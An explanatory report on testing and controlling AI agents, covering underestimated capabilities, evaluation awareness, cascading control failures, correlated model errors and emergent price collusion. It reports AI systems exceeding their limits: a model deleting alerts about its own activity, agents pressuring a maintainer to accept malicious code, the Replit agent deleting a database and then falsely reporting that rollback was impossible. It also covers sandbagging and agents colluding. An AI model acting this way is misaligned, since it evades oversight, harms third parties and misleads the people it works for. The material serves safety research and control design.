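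Real attempts may not be independent, however. An average success rate of 1 per cent over a hundred tasks could mean that the system has a 1 per cent chance at each task, or that it always succeeds at one and never at the other 99. In the second case, repeating a failed task 500 times achieves nothing. Someone also has to recognise a success. A program can try 500 passwords and stop at the one that opens the account, but a person with 500 chemical recipes, only one of them correct, may never find out which it is. Single-attempt tests therefore understate deployed ability most where users can check results easily, as they often can when breaking into computers.

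### Surprises during testing in 2026

A developer can underestimate its own model even in a test it designed. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter article from February 2026, describes a simulated cyberattack that OpenAI used to test its model GPT-5.3-Codex. The defences detected the model and notified it, which should have meant failure. But the model found a login credential the testers had accidentally left exposed, used it to delete the alerts about its own activity, and finished the task. OpenAI called this "realistic but unintended tradecraft". The company also gave the model its first "High" rating for cyber security, so the model's route was more surprising than its general level of skill, but a safeguard may block only the routes its designers thought of.

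AISI underestimated the models' skill too. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company doing sensitive research, and left no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

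The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The main ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), were that the network had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the results, which AISI considers "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

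AISI had an earlier surprise when agents it was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, as its *Incident Report* disclosed in August 2026. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full ability, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

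AISI had deliberately left the internet open to the agents, so they did not break out of their sandbox. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

Ability explains only part of the incident. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. In others, agents behaved the same way despite correct instructions. Nobody had told them not to deceive people, because AISI was unsure whether models trained to behave well needed that instruction. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

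Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to study the model's inclination to attack. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most marked in Mythos 5. A deployer therefore shouldn't treat a model's correct answer about the consequences of an action as evidence that it won't take that action.

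### When a model recognises the test

Mythos 5's assumption that its targets were simulated is an extreme case of a common problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, the pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This figure does not measure how often the thought changed the model's behaviour.

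Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to this. Investigators examine the model's internal workings for signs that it is treating a situation as a test and that this affects a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43 per cent of the company's automated audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. It criticises Anthropic for not estimating whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody knows which way to correct the results.

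An OpenAI study by Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), every model respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The result depended on what the model thought the test was for. It succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when it took the test to be about resisting prompt injection, perhaps because it then treated the warning as a trick.

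OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test could rank the models even though it gave the wrong failure rate. However, six models are a small sample, and the test cases were only roughly comparable to the real ones.

These studies concern inclination. Tests of capability have a further weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers this possible, either on human instructions or by the model's own choice. A model might do it, for example, to improve its chances of deployment. An artificially low score on a dangerous task would be particularly harmful, because developers often treat a low score on such a task as a reason to release a model.

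### Finding out what a system can do

One way to close the gap is to measure the system's abilities and choose safeguards to match. This starts with thorough elicitation, in which testers remove refusals and provide good tools, plenty of time and many attempts. OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which have a large computing budget and change the tasks as they search for misbehaviour. These auditors have found models that used other people's credentials or removed checks that blocked their work.

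A developer can set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. For example, it might decide in advance to offer a model only to vetted customers if the model can break into a test network. Because tests tend to understate ability, the developer should set the thresholds below the level of ability that worries it.

The margin may need to be large to allow for repeated attempts. If the developer will accept a 10 per cent chance of at least one success in 500 attempts, each attempt must have no more than about a 0.021 per cent chance of succeeding (1 − 0.9^(1/500) ≈ 0.00021). By the 3/*n* rule, the developer would need about 14,000 failures in a row to be confident of that. At $50 a run, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success in Zero Energy, testing this one task would cost about $700,000. For long tasks, it is more practical to test the separate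 steps and strengthen the safeguards once the model can do most of them.

A staged release starts with a limited release to people who will try things the testers did not, but it can miss rare events. An ability that shows up once in 100,000 tasks has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the first 10,000. Staged release also doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

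A system needs retesting after an update, a new tool or a longer time limit. It may need retesting even if the deployer has changed nothing, since attackers' models improve too. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

The main objection to relying on a safety margin is that abilities can increase suddenly. A safety margin depends on a model showing partial success before it succeeds fully, but the success rate in Zero Energy rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% of completed runs with GPT-6 Astra. A developer watching only that rate would have had no warning, though scores for the separate steps might have given some.

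Testers also look only for abilities that someone has thought of. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #197* that AI will keep gaining abilities that nobody considered in advance, some of which will seem obvious only in hindsight. OpenAI accepts that it can't test a model in every possible situation, and that evidence good enough for one generation may not be good enough for the next. The July incident at AISI showed that the conditions that bring out a model's full ability can also let it do harm.

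### Limiting what any ability can reach

The alternative is to restrict the system's surroundings so that it has few ways to use an unexpected ability. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose governing AI systems by their deployment context, affordances and permissions. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) states in its summary that capability-based methods are not yet mature enough to support systematic governance. The proposal is about loss of control over advanced AI, but an ordinary deployer can also ask about a system's context, affordances and permissions.

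Deployment context means what the system is for and where it works. The deployer asks whether the stakes are high, as they are in critical infrastructure or military use, and whether a failure could spread to other systems. Affordances are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, such as tools or an internet connection. For each one, the deployer asks whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible. Permissions are the authorisations to use those affordances. Under the proposal, the deployer follows the principle of least privilege in granting them and weighs the benefits of broader permissions against the loss of human oversight.

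The stakes are modest for the shop, though the agent is connected to the payment system. The code tool fails the second question because a calculator would handle partial refunds and do nothing else. To tighten permissions, the shop could cap the daily total as well as keeping the £100 limit. It can make these changes without knowing whether the model can write a program that would drain its account.

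In a follow-up to the incident, AISI (2026) also concluded that its own test environments must prevent harm regardless of whether the models "behave as expected". AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

Limits can fail too, and people may not notice when they do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, in transcripts that the search had missed. A limit therefore needs its own test, such as trying to reach an outside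 address from within the sandbox before the model starts.

The approach also depends on knowing what the model can do. A deployer can't list everything a tool makes possible without some idea of how the model could use it. A sandbox that contained earlier models may not contain a newer one, as AISI's escape experiment showed. Limits reduce the number of abilities a deployer has to worry about, but someone still has to test whether the system can get past those limits.

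Restrictions can also make a system useless, as with a refund agent that can't pay refunds. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed. Apollo Research expects economic and strategic pressure to push organisations towards giving AI systems more access in more important settings, and warns that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant it. A deployer can resist some of this pressure by adding access one task at a time, with an expiry date and a new test for each addition.

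Some harmful abilities need no tools. If a shopping assistant can give persuasive but dangerous medical advice, restricting its access to the order database won't prevent this, and it has to talk to customers to do its job. The shop can use software to block medical answers, but only once it has realised that the assistant might give them. The model's developer is better placed to discover such abilities, because it can test the model without its safeguards and compare many uses. The deployer knows which tools and permissions the model will have, so the two need to share what they know before launch and whenever either changes something.

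## Cascading control failures: when one safeguard brings down the next

The refund agent works under several controls: a returns policy in its system prompt, a £100 limit on each payment, a monitor that checks refunds, and staff who review what the monitor flags. These controls protect the shop much less if one depends on another. In a cascading control failure, one control's failure disables, misleads or overloads the next.

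### Misled, overloaded or weak in the same place

Suppose a software update cuts the monitor off from the order records. The monitor then finds nothing wrong with any refund, so it marks them all as checked. Staff could have spotted many of the bad claims, but the mark misleads them into approving the refunds without opening the orders.

A control can also fail because it is overloaded. Suppose the update makes the monitor flag 60 refunds an hour instead of 20. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can handle 30 an hour, so the queue grows by 30 an hour and reaches 240 after an eight-hour shift, another full day's work. The reviewer can keep up only by halving the time spent on each refund or by approving them in batches.

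In a common-cause failure, several controls fail at once because they share a weakness. If the agent and the monitor both work from an outdated copy of the returns policy, they will approve the same wrong claims. This is not a cascade, because neither control caused the other to fail. But it defeats the same layers of defence, so a threat model should cover both cascades and common-cause failures.

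An error can also spread without causing a cascade. Suppose the agent enters a refund of £83 instead of £38. The payment system pays it, the accounts record it and the monthly report includes it. No control has stopped working because of the mistake, and the shop may still catch it when it checks its bank statement. To tell a cascade from a common-cause failure, investigators can ask whether the later control would have worked if the earlier one had. In a cascade it would have, but in a common-cause failure, repairing one control leaves the other as weak as before.

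### What a shared weakness does to the odds

Suppose three controls each miss 10 per cent of failures. If their misses are independent, only 0.1 per cent of failures get past all three (0.1³ = 0.001).

Now suppose that a fifth of each control's misses come from one shared cause, such as the outdated policy. That cause makes all three controls miss the same 2 per cent of failures (0.2 × 0.1). The other 8 percentage points of each control's misses are still independent, so the joint miss rate is approximately

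0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205

or about 2 per cent, which is twenty times higher. Out of 10,000 failures, about 205 would get past all three controls instead of 10.

A fourth control with the same weakness would reduce the rate only from 2.05 to 2.00 per cent. A fourth control that also misses 10 per cent of failures, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to about 0.2 per cent. When choosing a new control, the shop should therefore care less about how good it is by itself than about whether it misses different failures from the existing controls.

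In a cascade, one control's failure makes the next more likely to fail. Suppose a monitor and staff each normally miss 10 per cent of bad refunds. If their failures were independent, together they would miss 1 per cent. But if staff miss half of the bad refunds that the monitor has marked as checked, the two controls together miss 5 per cent (0.1 × 0.5).

### How often language models make the same mistakes

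Companies increasingly use one language model to check another, so they need to know how much the models' mistakes overlap. Software engineers faced a similar question decades ago, when they hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make different errors. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that the programs often failed on the same inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs written by language models fail independently, using twelve models, most of them small or fairly old, and 224 programming problems. When five programs voted on each answer, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell to 24 per cent when all five programs came from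 the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. A deployer that uses the same model with a second prompt as a reviewer therefore adds very little protection.

Models from different companies also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself.

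These figures show how often two models agree when both are wrong, but the joint-miss calculation also requires the rate at which both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) combines the two in one measure. It compares 38 models on ten benchmarks and adjusts for wrong answers that almost every model tends to choose. On its scale, 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing had the most similar structure and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore reduce shared failures, though it doesn't eliminate them.

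The overlap can be much larger in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often went against it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts of real events. The errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

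*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested models on reviewing work rather than answering exam questions. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by that model, each in a new session, found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One such review plus one by a different company's model found 56.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song also lacked the raw output of the same-model reviews, so their results are less certain.

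Automated tests written by a model can have the same weakness. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which such tests repeated the mistakes of the model that wrote the code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore treats different brand names as weak evidence of independence and recommends measuring how much the models' mistakes overlap, both initially and after every model update. It also points out that a mixed group of models can't correct a mistake in the specification they all work from, such as the shop's outdated policy.

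The shop can measure the overlap itself by having the agent and the monitor separately check the same 500 claims that it knows to be bad. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 50 and the monitor misses 50. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 5 of the same claims (50 × 50 / 500). If a fifth of each one's misses had a common cause, both would miss about 13. The test covers only the kinds of bad claim that the shop thought to include, but it is better evidence about the shop's own controls than a published benchmark is.

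### The Replit deletion, control by control

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, which lets customers create software by describing what they want. After more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Cisco classifies the case as excessive agency because the agent exceeded its authority without an attacker's involvement. Most of the details come from Lemkin and SaaStr. The Stack notes that he did not publish the full sequence of prompts, and that the app was arguably a test project, so calling it "production" may overstate its status.

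The first control was a code freeze, Lemkin's instruction that the agent should change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only text in the model's input, like the refund agent's thirty-day rule, and SaaStr says Replit's platform had no way to enforce it.

Permissions should have been the next barrier, but the agent could run commands that destroyed data. This is reasonable on a development database, where a coding agent has to create and delete tables as it works. It was dangerous here because the app used one database for both development and live data, although SaaStr had assumed there were two. The decision not to separate them removed one control and made another, the agent's permissions, unsafe.

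After the deletion, Lemkin relied on the agent's incorrect report that he could not roll the database back because all earlier versions were gone. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. That explanation is generated text like the rest of its output, so it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

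The last control, Replit's backups, worked. The company's introductory guide already described how to return an app and its database to an earlier state, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself despite what the agent had told him.

The deletion resulted from a rule that no software enforced and a missing separation. It was a loss of integrity through permitted actions, but not much of a cascade. The cascade came afterwards, when false information from the agent nearly kept Lemkin from using a recovery system that worked. If he had believed it and started again from nothing, he would have lost data that could have been recovered.

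Replit responded by separating the development and live databases. According to its documentation, the agent can no longer modify the live database and can inspect it only through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because changes to the development database's structure, such as deleting a table, carry over when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the live data in that column is lost. Preventing this kind of deletion therefore depends on how carefully the user reads the approval screen.

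Replit also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the mode but said it would not truly enforce a freeze.

### Loops that nobody stopped

Retrying a failed step is a kind of control, since many faults disappear on the second attempt. It becomes harmful when the fault is permanent and nothing limits the number of attempts.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, includes such a case. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes how an accounting agent made more than 15,000 calls to other software in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions, and no attacker was involved. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) adds that the agent was correcting a financial company's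 ledger when it encountered a corrupted empty value. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem.

The tool's failure could have protected the company if it had stopped the task. Instead it set off the retries, which interfered with systems that had been working properly. The company may have had a monthly budget, but budgets often react too late. InfoQ (2026) explains that budget controls for cloud services act when the bill arrives, while alerts on particular actions can work as the agent takes them. The costs can also go unnoticed because, as a researcher at the security company Forcepoint observes in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work.

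The Five Eyes agencies' hypothetical scenario of agents that keep replanning combines several of these failures. Replanning is meant to help agents recover from a bad plan, but here it overloads the system. Agents then accept invented results from one another, which makes the system less able to detect when one of them picks a malicious tool. The scenario shows why the order of failures matters. A limit on replanning would have prevented the overload, and checking that each step had really finished would have caught the invented results. An approved list of tools, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends, would have blocked the malicious tool even after the first two failures.

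### Applying STPA to the refund agent

A team that examines each part separately can miss these sequences, because every part may be working as designed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed for safety-critical industries, examines how the parts control one another. The Five Eyes agencies recommend it for agents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to AI, on the view that accidents happen when a system of controls no longer keeps a process within safe bounds.

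The analysis starts with losses, the outcomes to prevent. For the shop, these are paying out money it does not owe and turning away customers who deserve a refund. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as the agent being able to pay the same claim twice.

The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. Staff set the agent's policy and limits, and can stop it. The agent sends refund requests to the payment system, which moves the money. The payment system sends confirmations back to the agent, and the monitor sends reports to staff.

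The team then asks how each instruction in the diagram could be unsafe. STPA uses four standard possibilities, applied here to the agent's refund requests.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The agent never pays a valid claim |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The agent pays a claim outside the returns period |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the order record arrives |
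| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent keeps paying a claim it has already settled |

Finally, the team looks for causes. Barrett and colleagues organise these by the parts of a control system: the controller's rules and its model of the situation, the means of carrying out its instructions, the process it controls, the sensors that report back, and any delays. The example in the last row could start with a delay. On a busy day, the payment system pays a refund but takes ten minutes to confirm it. The agent's records still show the claim as unpaid, so the agent tries again. Each payment is under the £100 limit, so none is blocked. The monitor flags every one of the hundreds of duplicates, and the reviewers fall behind.

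No component broke in this example, and a better model might not have helped, because the agent acted on the information it had. The analysis suggests two simple remedies. The payment system should refuse a second refund for the same item, and the agent should check a payment's status before retrying it.

STPA depends on an accurate diagram. If SaaStr had done the analysis before the deletion, it would probably have drawn two databases, because it believed there were two, so the team has to check the diagram against the real system. The method also doesn't estimate how likely each sequence is, so the shop still needs tests and records of past failures to decide what to fix first. Barrett and colleagues limit their framework to a simple control system and leave systems with several agents to later work.

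### Controls that stop a cascade

An independent check should use different evidence from the control before it. For example, a monitor can compare the agent's account of a refund with the payment system's log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that several independent monitors compare agents' reports with system logs, and that agents be kept from altering those logs. It also suggests that agents validate one another's output and that several agents approve actions of moderate risk. Research on shared errors suggests that these checks by other agents will add less protection than the number of agents implies, especially if they all run on the same model.

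A control should also report when it can't do its check. A monitor that can't reach the order records should return "not checked" and hold the refund. Engineers call this failing closed, and it prevents the false reassurance that misled the staff in the first example. However, a broken monitor then delays refunds to honest customers.

Hard limits outside the model, such as the £100 limit and Replit's ban on changes to the live database, don't depend on the model's judgement, so they avoid many of the weaknesses that models share. The ordinary code that enforces them can still contain errors, and a limit works only for things that someone can define exactly.

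Spending and rate limits should cover totals as well as single actions. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes an OWASP example in which the cost of each step rises from about $0.001 to $0.50 over a hundred steps, because the agent processes a growing record. Every request stays within its own budget, but the total across many sessions reaches hundreds of dollars. In Mandiant's case, the agent made roughly 250 calls a minute at an average of about $3.33 each. If the calls were evenly spread, a limit of 100 calls per task would have stopped it after about 24 seconds and $333.

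An automatic stop, often called a circuit breaker, halts a task when its activity looks abnormal, for instance when the same step keeps failing. Forcepoint simulated a research agent that read a poisoned source listing endless related topics. Without safeguards, the agent made 500 calls, the simulation's maximum. With a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow topics and a circuit breaker, it made one call. This vendor demonstration used a simulated tool and doesn't show how often such a strict stop would interrupt legitimate research.

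Stopping the agent can also cause harm. If the shop halts it after a payment but before it records the payment, the next agent to pick up the task may pay again. The stop should therefore take effect between transactions where possible, and leave a record of unfinished work. The shop should also group similar cases into one alert, since a thousand separate alerts would overload staff.

Isolation limits how far a cascade can spread. InfoQ advises running each agent's work in its own cloud account, where a policy can block expensive machines without affecting anything else. The accounting agent could have worked on a copy of the ledger and submitted its corrections for a separate program to apply. It might still have run up a large bill, but it would have been much less likely to disrupt live transactions.

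### What human approval can catch

Later controls cannot repair the damage from an irreversible action, such as deleting records without a backup. The Five Eyes agencies therefore recommend human approval before high-impact actions, and say that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need it. An agent that makes this decision itself could skip the approval by misjudging the risk. The agencies specifically recommend that the software hold any request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

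The agencies give no figures for how many bad actions human approvers catch, but individual cases suggest when approval works. The person who refused the malicious code in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise could inspect it first, and the agent could not add it without permission. Lemkin also required his agent to ask before it acted, but only through an instruction. His case also shows that a person may at first believe an agent's false account, even when correct documentation is available.

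Approval takes time, which limits how much an organisation can use it. If the shop's staff spent two minutes on each of ten thousand monthly refunds, approvals would take about 333 hours a month, the work of more than two full-time employees. If only 3 per cent of refunds needed approval, the work would take ten hours. Nobody could approve the accounting agent's 250 calls a minute one by one. For work this fast, a person can approve a plan and a budget in advance, and software can stop the agent if it departs from the plan or exceeds the budget.

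Frequent approval requests may also make reviewers less careful. If 99 of every 100 requests are fine, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99 per cent of the time and has little reason to slow down. Reserving approval for serious or unusual cases makes each request more noticeable, but it relies on the monitoring software to select those cases, so the reviewer never sees a bad refund that the software fails to flag.

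An approver who sees only the agent's summary is likely to repeat the agent's mistake, so the two controls share a weakness. The shop should also show the approver the original order, the customer's message and the amount already refunded. For a database change, the screen should list the records that will be lost and show whether a tested backup exists.

The shop can measure how often its approvers miss bad claims by mixing a few known bad ones into their normal work and blocking payment on those whatever the approver decides. If approvers pass 30 out of 100, the shop can use a 30% miss rate in its calculations and test whether shorter queues or a clearer screen would lower it. Requests that nobody answers should expire without payment, because approving them automatically would remove the human check just when staff are busiest.

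## Emergent coordination: what agents do together that none does alone

The refund agent's controls all concern a single agent. A company may soon run a hundred copies of a useful agent, and its rivals may run their own. These agents may begin to coordinate, although nobody designed them to. They can also do harm together without coordinating, and the remedy depends on how the harm came about.

### Aggregation, correlation, coordination and collusion

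Suppose a company runs 100 agents that all use a stock-checking service built for 500 requests a minute. Each agent keeps to the company's limit of 10 requests a minute, but when all of them are busy, the service receives 1,000 requests a minute and fails. This is aggregation, in which separate acts add up to a harm that none of them would cause alone. It can happen even if the agents don't know that the others exist. Halving each agent's limit would prevent the overload, but on a quiet day with 20 agents at work, they could use only 100 of the 500 requests available each minute. A single limit of 500 requests a minute for the whole group would protect the service and still let the agents use its full capacity.

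Correlation means that similar agents react alike to the same event. Suppose 100 agents normally send two requests a minute each to a service that can handle 500 a minute, or about eight a second. After a brief network fault, all 100 retry in the same second. The service may fail even though the total for that minute is well within its limit. The agents retry together because they run on the same model and encountered the same fault, not because they responded to one another. Models used as checks can share errors in much the same way. Making each agent wait for a random time before retrying would spread out the requests.

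Agents coordinate when they adjust to one another. If the 100 agents noticed when the service was busy and began to take turns, they would be coordinating, and the company would probably be pleased. Collusion is coordination against the interests of those the agents serve. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to check another's work but always accepts it because that keeps the success rate high, leaving the company without the check it is paying for.

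Economists use "collusion" to describe sellers cooperating against their customers. An agent that colludes to keep prices high may serve its owner's financial interests but also expose the owner to legal trouble.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Pricing is the best-studied case of agents coordinating without being told to. In the usual experiment, simulated sellers set prices over many rounds, and customers favour the cheaper sellers. Researchers compare the results with the competitive price, at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price alone. Fish and colleagues used language models as the sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) and found that prices settled above the competitive level. Rewording the instructions changed how high prices went, but they stayed above that level.

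A little arithmetic explains why a seller might hold its price up without any agreement. Suppose two sellers each earn £10 a day at a high price and £8 at the competitive price. One that undercuts the other earns £14 on the first day, after which its rival cuts prices too and both earn £8 from then on. Let δ be the value today, in pounds, of £1 earned tomorrow. Keeping the price high pays if

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 8δ / (1 − δ)

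which simplifies to δ ≥ (14 − 10) / (14 − 8) ≈ 0.67. A seller that values tomorrow's pound at 67p or more should keep its price high, while one that cares only about today should undercut. The threat of a price war also depends on information, because a seller that can't observe its rival's prices doesn't know when to retaliate.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. In each round an agent learned its own price, sales and profit, but not the formula that determined demand. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods, and varied how much agents could learn about rivals' past prices.

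| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model than the other | 21% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
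| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The patient agents often said they set their prices to avoid a price war. Differences between sellers in patience or data weakened the effect, as the theory predicts, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers raised prices further than two, though they took longer, and with five the effect nearly vanished. Real markets often have more than two sellers and a mixture of software, so the 22 per cent figure is probably a poor guide to them.

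The way a company connects a model to the market also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the goods are identical and the cheaper seller makes every sale, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. When both agents received the full record of both sellers' prices and chose a price every round, they kept prices high. Other agents received a summary of past rounds and, every 25 rounds, chose a set of probabilities from which software drew their prices. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level. In some markets that paired the two kinds of agent, one held a high price while the other undercut it, and both stayed above cost. A regulator or company that examined only the model and its prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

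There is little evidence yet from real markets with language-model agents, but older pricing software offers a comparison. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Some agents coordinate openly if they have the means. In a simulated market described in a forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, agents were told only to maximise profit and were given an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used it to form cartels. One agent proposed to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". A monitor could easily catch a message like that, but it would have less evidence to work with in the experiments described in *Institutional AI* (2026), where simulated firms run by language models divided up markets without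 exchanging any messages.

### Telling coordination from coincidence

High prices do not prove coordination. Both sellers' costs may have risen, or two copies of a model may default to the same round number. Bichler and colleagues also tested seven simpler learning algorithms. When two copies of one algorithm, UCB, competed, the price stayed 93 per cent of the way from cost to the maximum allowed, although each copy learned only from its own profits. The two copies may simply have moved in step. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended in the competitive range after ten million rounds.

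An experimenter can get better evidence by forcing one agent to cut its price for a single round. A rival that is coordinating with that agent will respond, perhaps by cutting its own price for a while and then returning to the high one, while a rival that ignores the other agent will carry on as before. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, an earlier study of algorithms that do not use language, found this pattern of temporary punishment followed by a gradual return to cooperation.

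Changing an agent's partner or goal helps to rule out other explanations. Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted agents priced competitively, even though they used the same model in the same market as the patient agents. The patient agents' high prices were therefore not just a default behaviour of the model or a failure to understand the market.

Reading the agents' reasoning is a less reliable way to detect collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. They measured separately whether a model's written reasoning reflected its intentions and whether it reflected the factors that drove its prices. The most collusive model's reasoning disclosed its intention to cooperate but misrepresented how it set prices. The model whose reasoning best matched how it set prices also kept prices above the competitive level.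 An accurate account of each decision may therefore contain nothing that a monitor would recognise as collusion.

Researchers can also measure the group as a whole. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a game with hidden traitors in which one score measures how often the loyal agents agree and another measures how consistently the traitors vote together. Such scores are easy to calculate, but copies of the same model may agree without responding to one another.

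A stricter measure is whether the group contains information that its members lack. Suppose three agents each post a 0 or a 1 every minute. Two of them choose at random, and the third always makes the total even. Each agent's record looks like coin tosses, and any two records look unrelated, but anyone who knows two of the numbers can work out the third. Three independent agents choosing at random would produce three bits a minute, while this group produces only two. The missing bit measures a pattern that exists only among all three, so a monitor that compared agents in pairs would never find it.

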